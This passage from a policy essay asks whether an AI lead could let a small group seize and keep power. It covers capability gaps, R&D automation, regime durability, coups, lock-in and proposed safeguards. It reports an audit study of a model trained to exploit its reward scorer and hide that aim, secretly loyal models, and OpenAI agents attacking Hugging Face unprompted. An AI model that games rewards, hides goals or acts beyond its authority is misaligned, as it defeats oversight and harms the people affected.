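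*Inside the AI Index* (2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes the American lead as nearly gone, with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March. Epoch and Stanford may disagree because they measure different things. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* relies partly on Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. Anthropic's rating there was 1,503, compared with 1,449 for Alibaba, the highest-rated Chinese developer listed. On the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to Alibaba's about 58% of the time. Votes on chat answers may miss differences in how well models do long or difficult tasks, which would matter more to a group seeking power.

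None of these figures measures relative power. At the current pace, seven months of progress adds about eight ECI points, but nobody has shown how much an army or a research laboratory would gain from eight points.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Published rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, and developers use their best systems internally first. Epoch gives this as another reason its estimate of the open-weight lag may be too low.

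For example, Anthropic recently let selected partners use its Claude Mythos Preview model to find and fix software flaws before the public could use it. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated from Anthropic's internal scores that the company made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. The article warns that Anthropic may have tuned the model to its own tests, and that the jump may have been a one-off gain from building a larger model. If a developer did make six months' progress in two and kept the result to itself, its lead would grow by four months without any change in the public rankings.

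Public rankings of models are misleading when one developer holds its models back much longer than the others do. If every developer released its models three months late, the hidden gaps would be the same as the public ones. But a group that wanted exclusive access would have a strong reason to wait longer.

Outsiders might not notice an intelligence explosion. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that one may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Nearly all the evidence comes from what companies choose to publish.

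### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Accelerating growth could affect the size of a lead, and its most likely cause would be AI that does AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The fastest-rising figure comes from Anthropic's own automation index. The share of research and development that the company's AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, as rated by Anthropic's own models. AI also wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025.

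Progress has accelerated much less than these percentages might suggest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's engineers now struggle to review all the code Claude writes. This illustrates Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up part of a process helps only so much, because the remaining parts still take as long as before. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

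Researchers disagree about how much more productive a developer's staff would have to become to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic has estimated that doubling it would take roughly ten times the productivity gain the company had observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast, which would put the threshold much closer than Anthropic estimated.

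Outside measurements show some effect. According to Epoch, contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Yet the best ECI score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also thinks researchers have become noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

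*The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, defines a threshold for the feedback loop beyond which AI would keep accelerating AI progress even if developers added no more people or computing power. Chan and colleagues cite this work and conclude that AI's productivity gains haven't reached the threshold, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

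What happens after full automation depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, software quality A improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the amount of research labour, λ is how much extra labour helps and β is how much harder progress gets as software improves. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more labour, so E rises with A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, in other words if λ/β, the "returns to research effort", is above 1.

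Central estimates of λ/β for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. On average λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. If two developers had equal computing power and one automated its research three months before the other, the leader's software quality would be about 1.6 times the follower's at the start of that period and more than 10 times at the end.

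Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are weak support for a forecast. For two of the three areas, the range of uncertainty includes values below 1, which would mean that progress slowed down. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. If the experiments researchers use to test ideas had to grow along with the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not cause an explosion. One large training run can also take three months or more, so a three-month lead might amount to a single run.

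### Why a lead might decide nothing

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, contains the best-known argument against a sudden transformation. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that use those methods, and the adoption of those products. They expect adoption to take decades because people and organisations have to change how they work. Electric motors, for example, did little for factories until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. They also distinguish capability from power, because a system can be very good at solving problems without controlling anything that matters.

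On this view, a developer three months ahead has little more than a better product. It still needs electricity, factories and permission to operate, and more capable software alone cannot disarm a rival's army. A foreign power with nuclear missiles could still threaten to use them.

Chips can also offset a lead in software. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's present computing power could run the equivalent of about 20 million human researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's systems. A rival whose software needed four times as much computing power per copy could run as many copies as the leader if it had four times as many chips. But the extra chips wouldn't help if the leader's systems could solve problems that no number of weaker copies could.

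The cost of the largest AI systems may exclude people more effectively than a lead measured in months. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) warns that the few organisations able to afford these systems might capture most of the value the systems create, but it maintains that people and legislators could still choose a less centralised arrangement.

If someone stole the leader's model weights, the lead could end in a day. Others catch up even without theft, and Chan and colleagues list the spread of capabilities among the things that could preserve checks on power. They also accept that AI might become superhuman in a few fields long before it became superhuman in general, and that experiments, supply chains and regulation might slow technological progress even after that.

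MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that physical bottlenecks would delay growth but not prevent it. Advanced factories and power stations usually take one to three years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months. They calculate that a robot costing $100,000 could do $250,000 of work a year and pay for itself in under six months, so the number of robots could double in about that time. A country that waived its planning rules while others kept theirs would soon have most of the world's industry.

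This reply supports fast growth better than it supports a decisive lead. Its fastest example of building a factory took ten months, which is longer than the average gap in AI between the United States and China. If the follower stayed seven months behind, it would have similar AI before the leader had finished one new factory. The leader would benefit more if it already had factories to convert, or if the number of robots doubled so quickly that the first country to start stayed far ahead.

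A better reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a small group need not wait for the whole economy to adopt AI. A developer uses its own systems first, and digital work can change much faster than factories. Chan and colleagues suggest that, in cyberspace, a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. It could not do so if defenders used AI to repair their systems just as fast, which Chan and colleagues consider possible.

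### How long would be enough?

Neither side says how many months ahead the group would need to be. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a country or coalition that became much more powerful than the rest of the world combined could become a world government in practice. Chan and colleagues write that checks on power work only while nobody can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others", but do not say how large an advantage that would take. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that no lead in capability is decisive until the leader has put its AI to use across its economy and armed forces, which could take decades.

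The 1/r formula gives a rough idea of what the first standard would require. Suppose the leader has a fifth of the world's AI chips and everyone else is three months behind. The leader needs a 4 to 1 advantage per chip to match all the others combined, and reaches it with one month left. With a one-month lead, it would not reach that advantage until it had about ten days left. If growth stopped at the ceiling described earlier, a leader three months ahead would equal or exceed everyone else combined for about three and a half months. Under steady growth with a doubling every six months, the same leader would never match them.

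Three and a half months would be ample time for a coup but not much for building an army. A group that wanted to dominate other countries would need to keep its advantage until it had turned better AI into weapons and industry, which would probably take a year or more at present construction speeds. Rivals would also have time to notice, and if Powell's model applies, a fast enough shift in power could lead them to attack first.

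The group might need a much smaller lead to take over its own government. It would have to stay ahead of only the officials, auditors and competitors able to stop it, and only until they could no longer act. A lead of a few months could be enough if the army and the ministries already depended on the group's systems. Otherwise, the group would first have to persuade them to adopt those systems, which could easily take longer than any lead that developers have held since GPT-4.

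## Would exclusive control last?

A group that used a lead of a few months to take sole power would have to keep that power after its rivals caught up. Some groups have ruled for generations without AI. The Bolsheviks' regime lasted 74 years, and the regime that emerged from the Mexican Revolution lasted 85.

### Regimes born in revolution

*Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) examines all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015 to explain why some survive severe crises while others collapse without one. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (Levitsky and Way, 2022), the opening chapter of a later book from the same project, compares the 20 revolutionary regimes it identifies since 1900 with more than 300 other autocracies. A regime counts as revolutionary if a mass movement from outside the state violently overthrew the old rulers,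 the old army and police collapsed, and the new rulers tried to transform society by force.

Of the revolutionary regimes, 71% lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19% of the others. If the risk of collapse were constant, it would be about 1.1% a year for revolutionary regimes and 5.4% for the others. Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II* gives average lifespans of nearly 40 years for revolutionary regimes and 15 years for the others. The revolutionary average is bound to rise, because nine of the twenty revolutionary regimes were still in power when the chapter appeared.

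Lachapelle and colleagues trace this durability to war. Revolutionaries who seize property or attack a religion make powerful enemies at home and abroad, and the fighting that follows destroys some new regimes. Those that survive tend to have a united leadership, a loyal army and police force they built themselves, and no rival organisations. This makes it harder for insiders to defect, for officers to stage a coup and for crowds to organise. A ruling party alone doesn't have the same effect. Levitsky and Way point out that party regimes collapsed quickly in Pakistan in 1958 and Ghana in 1966, and that Cuba's revolutionaries didn't set up their Communist Party until six years after they took power.

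The difference in survival remains after controlling for income, growth, oil wealth and type of regime. But there are only twenty cases, and the winners here may also have been stronger to begin with, as Clarke cautions about violent revolutions.

Levitsky and Way would not count a takeover by people already in office as a revolution. They exclude military coups, and they exclude the Nazis because Hitler came to power through existing institutions. A group that used AI to take over from inside a government would therefore belong with the non-revolutionary autocracies, which seldom last thirty years, unless AI gave it the loyal forces and freedom from rivals that revolutionaries gained by fighting.

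### How dictators fall

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik classified how 303 dictators lost power by unconstitutional means after the Second World War.

| What removed the dictator | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A coup by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| A popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
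| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The table counts leaders rather than regimes, and many coups left the same elite in charge. It also omits dictators who died of natural causes in office or handed over power under the established rules.

Svolik distinguishes contested from established autocracy. In a contested autocracy, the ruler's allies can credibly threaten to remove him if he takes more than his share of power. But they can't see everything he does, and a rebellion might fail, so they let some encroachments pass. If he gets away with enough of them, his allies become too weak to threaten him, and the autocracy is established. Svolik finds that coups become less likely the longer a ruler has been in office, as this account predicts, although rulers who last may have been stronger from the start.

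*How Dictatorships Work* (2018), by Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, uses data on about 200 dictatorships to examine how one member of the group that seized power comes to dominate the rest. The group needs a leader, and the post gives him control over jobs and money. He cannot credibly promise not to use that control against his colleagues. They can restrain him only by threatening to act together, and the threat is believable if the group was united and disciplined before it took power. If it was divided, he can bargain with each faction separately and reward one at another's expense. Geddes, Wright and Frantz measure his dominance by signs such as personal control of the security service and the promotion of officers for loyalty.

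The Bolsheviks, who were not especially disciplined in 1917, fit this pattern. Joseph Stalin became the party's general secretary in 1922 and used his control of appointments and the ban on factions to defeat the other leaders by the end of the decade. Nikita Khrushchev, who later led the party, said that 98 of the 139 members and candidates elected to the Central Committee in 1934 had been arrested and shot.

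Stalin ignored repeated warnings before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. A few days after the invasion, he withdrew to his country house. Levitsky and Way cite an account in which senior colleagues found him alone in the dark, apparently expecting arrest. They left him in power, and he ruled until he died in 1953.

### Iran's regime after its leader's death

The Islamic Republic is one of the twenty revolutionary regimes. By 1983 Ayatollah Khomeini's followers had expelled their former partners, and the war with Iraq, which lasted until 1988, had turned the Revolutionary Guards into a large army. Khomeini died in 1989. In *The Shah, the Supreme Leader, the Same Miscalculation*, Takeyh (2026) writes that Khomeini's successor, Ali Khamenei, at first deferred to the president and senior clerics but later reduced parliament to a rubber stamp. Takeyh argues that elections had given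 Iranians a safe way to express grievances until Khamenei almost entirely removed it in his last decade. In January 2026 the regime killed thousands of people to put down nationwide protests.

On 28 February US and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei. The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, chose his son Mojtaba on 8 March, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* (2026). Mojtaba has not appeared in public since. Hafezi and McDowall (2026) reported in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* that he missed the main ceremonies of his father's funeral and sent no message. Officials say he is alive and in hiding for his safety. President Masoud Pezeshkian called communication with him "very difficult" in August, then said in September that they had met twice.

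Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* describes joint rule by six men from the Supreme National Security Council. Pezeshkian and the foreign minister are civilians, and the other four are current or former commanders. All six must consent to the biggest decisions. Hossein Taeb, who heads the Basij, a vast internal security militia, is partly outside their control and has overseen nearly 700 executions this year.

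Mojtaba may have more power than this suggests. Written orders still appear in his name, and the constitution requires the supreme leader to confirm the council's decisions. Nobody has announced the use of the procedure for replacing a leader who can't do his job, according to Outlook India's *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?*

The war has badly damaged Iran's economy, which was 10% smaller in the second quarter than a year earlier. In September oil exports averaged about a sixth of their pre-war level. On 4 December the country was under an American naval blockade, its currency had suffered a record fall and peace talks had stalled, according to The Straits Times' *Iran’s president says country is ready for dialogue with US*. But the same regime was still in office, and President Pezeshkian was hosting a summit of neighbouring states.

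Foreign enemies killed an established autocrat without ending his regime. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026), President Trump said the war had removed a "first set" and a "second set" of Iranian leaders, and he described the third as "very rational". The attack may have helped the regime at home. Hindustan Times reports that the war strengthened patriotic feeling and made unrest a less immediate threat. Commanders had also given lower ranks the authority to fire missiles, so that killing a few commanders would not stop the launches.

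Nine months is too short to judge whether the regime will last, and nobody has invaded Iran. Four of the twenty revolutionary regimes fell to foreign armies or to local forces with foreign military help: Finland's in 1918, Hungary's in 1919, Cambodia's in 1979 and Afghanistan's in 2001. Ground troops took the capital in all four cases.

### What loyal AI would change

Dictators fall most often to coups by insiders. AI that replaced officers and officials could remove this threat if it obeyed the ruler. He might then quickly reach established autocracy, where his allies can no longer threaten him, without spending years gradually taking power from them.

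A ruler with an AI army would depend on a new group of insiders, the people who maintain the AI and decide whose orders it accepts. An engineer or security chief who could change that setting might take over the whole army at once, whereas a plotter in a human army has to win over one battalion after another. The ruler could reduce this risk by requiring several people to approve any change, but those people could then act together against him.

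Most dictatorships already survive a leader's death, so AI would help less with succession than one might expect. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found that the regime survived in 92% of the 79 cases in which a dictator died in office between 1946 and 2014. AI could carry out a dead ruler's instructions and keep order while his colleagues chose a successor. But it would not settle who the successor should be unless the ruler had named one, and a named heir has a reason to remove the ruler early.

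Rulers who punish criticism have trouble finding out how many people oppose them. AI surveillance could give them a better estimate and uncover conspiracies early. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff in a country of some 16 million, and in 1989 they reported widespread discontent to the leadership. The regime fell anyway, largely because the Soviet Union would not send troops and local commanders would not fire on large crowds. Better information might not have saved the regime, but automated police might have fired on the crowds.

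### Would revolt become impossible?

As Hadshar argued, strikes would lose their force if AI did all the valuable work. Crowds also could not persuade automated soldiers to change sides. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that the rich and powerful would then have a reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income for people who had lost their jobs. Carvalho presents this as an extreme possibility, not a forecast.

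The argument assumes that rulers shared power because they needed ordinary people or feared them. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews several theories of why rulers extended the vote.

1. The rich had less to fear from poor voters as incomes became more equal. They could also move their money abroad if taxes rose.
2. Rulers feared revolt and gave people the vote to prevent it.
3. Rulers needed mass armies and the taxes to pay for them, and offered the vote in return. Most European laws on universal suffrage date from around major wars.
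4. Employers came to depend on educated workers, who gained bargaining power. This explains less about any single factory owner, who would have waited decades for a small share of the benefit.

Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason. Countries with heavily armed citizens are not much more likely to be democracies. Libyans owned 15.5 guns for every 100 people in 2007, but still needed NATO air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011.

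This is weak evidence against the theory. Gun ownership is a poor measure of people's ability to strike or mutiny, and strikes and mutinies brought down the tsar. The review also concentrates on transitions that rulers started or assisted and leaves out revolutions, the cases where fear of revolt was most justified. It even cites Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's electoral reform of 1832, who wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

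The theories about armies and workers are more worrying than the one about revolt. If rulers gave people the vote because they needed soldiers and skilled labour, automation would remove that reason even where nobody was planning to rebel. Von Knebel concludes that automated labour and rising inequality would threaten democracy most, and that automated armies and easier repression would add to the danger.

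However, countries may keep the vote for different reasons than they granted it. Von Knebel also cites research which found that income per head rises by about 20% after a country becomes democratic. That could help democracies outcompete autocracies as long as growth depends on free and educated people.

Even complete protection from revolt would not make a ruler safe. Uprisings and public pressure account for only about a fifth of the removals in Svolik's table. Their indirect effect is larger, because crowds sometimes convince officers that a ruler is finished, and the officers then stage a coup. A regime with no human officers would avoid that danger too. But until robots could also repair power lines and run mines, the people who did that work could shut down much of what the ruler depended on.

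### Dangers that would remain

A ruler with perfectly loyal AI could still lose a war. Foreign governments might have AI as good as his, and those with nuclear weapons could destroy his data centres. Iran's experience suggests that air strikes alone may not bring down a regime, but a regime that relied on AI could be more or less fragile than Iran's. AI copied across many sites would be hard to destroy, while a few large data centres would be easier targets than thousands of officers.

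Rulers would also go on making mistakes. Takeyh blames Khamenei's death partly on his failure to see how far the Middle East had changed after October 2023. Good AI advisers might have warned him, but a ruler can ignore advice or choose systems that tell him what he wants to hear. Replacing officials with AI that always obeyed would also remove people who sometimes prevent disasters by refusing orders. Still, error alone has rarely toppled the strongest regimes. China's Communists stayed in power after the Great Leap Forward, an industrial and farming campaign that caused tens of millions of deaths from famine.

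If several people ruled together, they would need to agree on whose orders the AI should follow when those orders conflicted. Each would worry that another might secretly change whom the AI obeyed. An AI built to protect every member's share might solve this problem by enforcing promises that rivals would not otherwise trust each other to keep, provided that all of them could check how it was built. But relying on the AI would be dangerous if its own aims differed from theirs, because it might remove the whole group from power.

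### The argument that control could last for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers how long an institution run by AI could keep the same goals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do any relevant work at least as well as people. The argument has five steps:

1. The founders record their goals in detail. They could store them in AI systems, or in digital copies of human minds, that can say how the founders would judge a situation nobody had foreseen. Digital files can be copied exactly, and error correction can repair damage to them.
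2. AGI does the institution's work. It does not age or retire, so no new generation takes over with different ideas.
3. The institution keeps its AI from drifting away from the goals. It compares many copies with one another and replaces any that have changed with the stored original.
4. Loyal AI also does the work of the police and the army, so nobody inside the institution can overthrow it.
5. Most of the world's economic and military power stands behind the institution, so no outside human force can defeat it. Copies in many places protect it against natural disasters.

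Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. That would be lock-in, in which an arrangement of power can no longer be changed for a very long time. They claim that this will be technically possible, but do not say that anyone is likely to build such an institution. The same methods could preserve a dictator's goals or a constitution that divided power among many people.

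Steps 2 and 4 assume that developers can make AI reliably follow goals someone else has chosen, which no developer can yet do. Step 5 assumes there are no foreign rivals. To meet that condition, a group that ruled one country would first have to win over or defeat most of the world's other powers.

Step 3 protects well against independent failures but poorly against flaws that all the copies share. Suppose an institution has three copies of its AI, and each has an independent 1% chance of going wrong in a given year. If the majority can always outvote and restore a faulty copy, the institution fails only when at least two go wrong in the same year, which has about a 1 in 3,400 chance of happening. With five copies, the chance is about 1 in 100,000. But the copies would run the same software, so a hidden flaw could affect all of them at once. If such a flaw had a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing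 each year, the institution would have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, however many copies it kept. Using several different designs would help, but the institution would then have to make sure they all understood the goals the same way.

Keeping goals fixed can also conflict with applying them to a changing world. Founders who wanted to protect "the nation" might not have said whether that included digital minds or people living on other planets. An AI might make serious mistakes if it could not interpret the term, or gradually change its meaning if it could interpret it freely. Consulting a stored copy of a founder's mind would help, but the founders might have disagreed with each other, and the answer could depend on who asked and how.

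Holden Karnofsky considers lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case that this century may be the most important in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says it relies partly on informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-In* later set out the reasoning in much more detail, but it could not give examples of institutions that had worked this way. Robin Hanson, an economist who criticised Karnofsky on this point, has argued elsewhere that large systems tend to decay from within. Old software, for instance, becomes harder to modify until its owners replace it.

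Revolutionary regimes have historically fallen far short of permanence. If they kept collapsing at a rate of about 1.1% a year, roughly a third would last a century and about one in 90,000 would last a thousand years. An institution would need a yearly risk of collapse about 16,000 times lower to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

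## What could keep control over AI divided?

Even if exclusive control over AI eventually collapsed, people could live under it for decades first. Most proposals therefore aim to stop a small group before it consolidates power. Davidson and colleagues think safeguards must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup.

### Rules and audits at the developers

In Russia, Iran and Czechoslovakia, the future rulers gained an armed force that the rest of the government could not command. AI systems loyal to one person or group, openly or secretly, could become such a force. Davidson and colleagues want developers to prohibit their models from assisting a coup, and to write the same rule into government contracts. Models that do AI research should also refuse to plant secret loyalties or help anyone bypass a company's security.

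Rules of this kind are easy to write, and some developers already publish them. Enforcing them against a powerful customer can have serious consequences for the developer, as Anthropic found with the Pentagon. A refusal will stop a determined government only if its other suppliers' models refuse too.

Rules also do nothing about a model's hidden loyalty if nobody has noticed it, so auditors would have to examine the models, their training data and their training code. In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested auditing on a model they had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that aim. Three of the four teams that investigated the model had access to its weights and training data, and they discovered the aim. The fourth team had only a customer's access and did not. An expert who expected an audit might hide a loyalty better, but the result suggests that auditors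 need access close to an employee's.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), promised access to outside evaluators, comparing them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI made the same commitment, but the blogger Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not fully kept it because they also want to protect their intellectual property. Another weakness is the conflict of interest that can arise when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Utah legislators are considering how to prevent this, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

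Davidson and colleagues also want developers to share their best capabilities with several independent parties, which would remove the advantage of exclusive access. Each new user might leak or misuse a dangerous system, although a developer can let outsiders use a model without giving them its weights. Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview to selected partners was a limited version of this, and the company chose those partners and could have dropped them. Access would be a stronger check if it went to bodies that neither the company nor the president could exclude, such as a technical office working for Congress.

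### Approval by several people

Developers could require several people's approval before anyone changes whose orders a model follows or runs a copy without safeguards. Legislators could impose the same rule on the armed forces. Such rules would make it harder for one executive, officer or engineer to take over an AI workforce.

Changes to a powerful AI system could require approval from several people who each hold a key. If any three of five holders can approve a change, a plotter who holds one key needs two allies. If all five must approve it, he needs four, but any single holder can also block an urgent repair. The number required matters much less if one person appoints all the holders, so a company, a court and a legislature might each appoint some of them.

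The closest existing model for dividing control over military AI is the control of American nuclear weapons. Launch crews work under a two-person rule, so no officer can fire a missile alone, but the president can order a launch without anyone's consent. The rule doesn't restrain the person in command, whom Davidson and colleagues worry about more than subordinates. They propose that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

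### Protection for whistleblowers

As the coalition example showed, secrecy can determine who ends up ruling. An employee who revealed a hidden loyalty, or a secret project for the chief executive, could warn rivals while they can still act together.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. It defines those risks mainly by deaths and property damage from certain kinds of incident, which do not include an illegal seizure of power. A Utah bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). It passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House opposed it. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

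Whistleblowing would do employers some harm through leaked trade secrets and mistaken accusations. The larger limitation is that whistleblowers can report only what they see. If AI systems did most of a developer's research, there might be no human witness if someone trained a secret loyalty into a model.

### Checks on the government's own AI

Davidson and colleagues recommend that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, so that one compromised model could not control all their weapons. The Pentagon already does this to some extent. In July 2025 it gave contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Buying from several suppliers costs more, and their systems may not work well together.

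Buying AI systems from several suppliers protects an army against a disloyal company, but not against a disloyal commander, who gives orders to all the systems. It may even help him, because he can replace a supplier whose model refuses his orders.

LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes requiring Congress to consent to major uses of AI in government, much as the Senate confirms senior officials. This requirement would substitute for the restraint that soldiers and civil servants now place on a president. It would make it harder to bypass the legislature, as happened in all three consolidations. It could also delay useful systems or give a hostile Congress another means of obstruction. No such procedure exists, and creating one would probably require a statute.

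### AI that obeys the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose training AI agents to refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them, much as soldiers have a duty to disobey unlawful commands. They call an agent that would break the law for its user an "AI henchman" and consider such agents most dangerous in government. Developers would have to build law-following agents, and legislators could bar officials from using any other kind.

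Developers' published rules contain parts of this idea, but no country requires it. Its drawbacks include slower work when the law is unclear and some mistaken refusals. Designers also have to decide whom the AI should obey when a president and a court disagree.

A harder problem is that rulers can change the law. Law-following AI would probably have carried out Hitler's decrees after the Enabling Act made them lawful. Such AI protects best against a group that has not yet won over or intimidated the legislature. It would still force a group seeking to change the law to act in public, which would give opponents more warning than if the AI were secretly loyal to that group.

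### Coup prevention with a different aim

Research on preventing coups has mostly examined how rulers protect themselves. In *Coup-Proofing* (1999), James Quinlivan studied Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Their rulers gave sensitive posts to relatives and members of trusted communities, built a second army alongside the regular one, and set up overlapping security agencies that watched the army and one another.

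In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin studied how rival armed forces affect coups, using data on 110 countries over fifty years. Coups were less likely to succeed where presidential guards, militarised police or militias balanced the army. But these forces angered regular officers, which could provoke new coup attempts, and a failed coup was more likely to turn into a civil war.

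The same methods, apart from favouring relatives, could protect a constitution if the rival forces answered to different institutions. For example, one AI system might serve the executive, while another from a different developer served the legislature and checked whether military orders were lawful. The elected parties in Germany and Portugal survived partly because some soldiers would fight for them, and the legislature would have similar support from its own AI system.

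De Bruin's findings suggest setting up such a system early, before an army that relies on AI has much to lose from it. They also suggest that the system would be dangerous, because two automated forces could fight each other. The existing American arrangement is weaker, because state governors normally command the National Guard but a president can take control of it.

Davidson and colleagues admit that a leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to power. They reply that removing some of them requires several institutions to agree, and that a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never try to seize power. A president could also misuse the fear of a coup, claiming to prevent one while putting his own allies in charge of the AI developers.

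### Do safety rules spread power or concentrate it?

Amodei wants developers to slow down so that safety work can keep up. In his September essay he gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked. He rejects a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

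He followed this on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) ("Anthropic delays training of its next AI model by at least six weeks") gives the details:

1. Developers assess a frontier model's risks when they start to train it, use it internally or release it, and they publish serious incidents.
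2. A public agency or licensed outsiders test and audit models, and officials can block training, use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company.
4. A developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and an agency can extend the wait.
5. Officials can stop a model that does not meet the safety and security standards for its level of capability.

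Amodei is mainly worried about accidents and misuse, but the waiting period would also slow the growth of a lead. Suppose an intelligence explosion would otherwise produce six generations of AI in six months. Five waits of 60 to 90 days would add 10 to 15 months, or less if researchers made progress with older models during the waits. In Powell's terms, a sudden shift in power would become more gradual, and legislatures and rivals would have time to respond.

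Foreign developers would not have to wait, so three waits could use up six to nine months of the American lead over China. Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, and he would protect it with tighter controls on chip exports.

Anthropic has delayed training its next model from November to January and is trying out a 14-day wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider can verify the delay, which the company announced eleven days after its shares began trading. It also notes that the company had already told investors in its prospectus about a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is unlikely to be invented, but this doesn't show that Anthropic would accept a longer one.

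Other critics worry about the power to block a model. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the large companies, which have many lawyers, to write the rules and shut others out. An official who could stop one developer and let its competitor continue might indeed choose the winner. The best reply is that the government already has such power, as its June export order to Anthropic showed, and a statute with clear procedures could restrict officials more than export law does.

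David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, had made a similar charge in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of spreading fear to encourage state laws that hurt start-ups. He called this a strategy of regulatory capture, in which a company gets its regulators to serve its interests. Amodei replied that Anthropic wanted such laws to exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

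These thresholds greatly weaken Sacks's charge, because a company that can pay for such a training run can also afford to write safety reports. They weaken it less where officials approve models one at a time, since an established company may know the officials better than a newcomer does.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argue in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. They also want limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human abilities. Developers would agree on capability thresholds and show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman had warned in September that AI could go very badly if power became concentrated in one person or company, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

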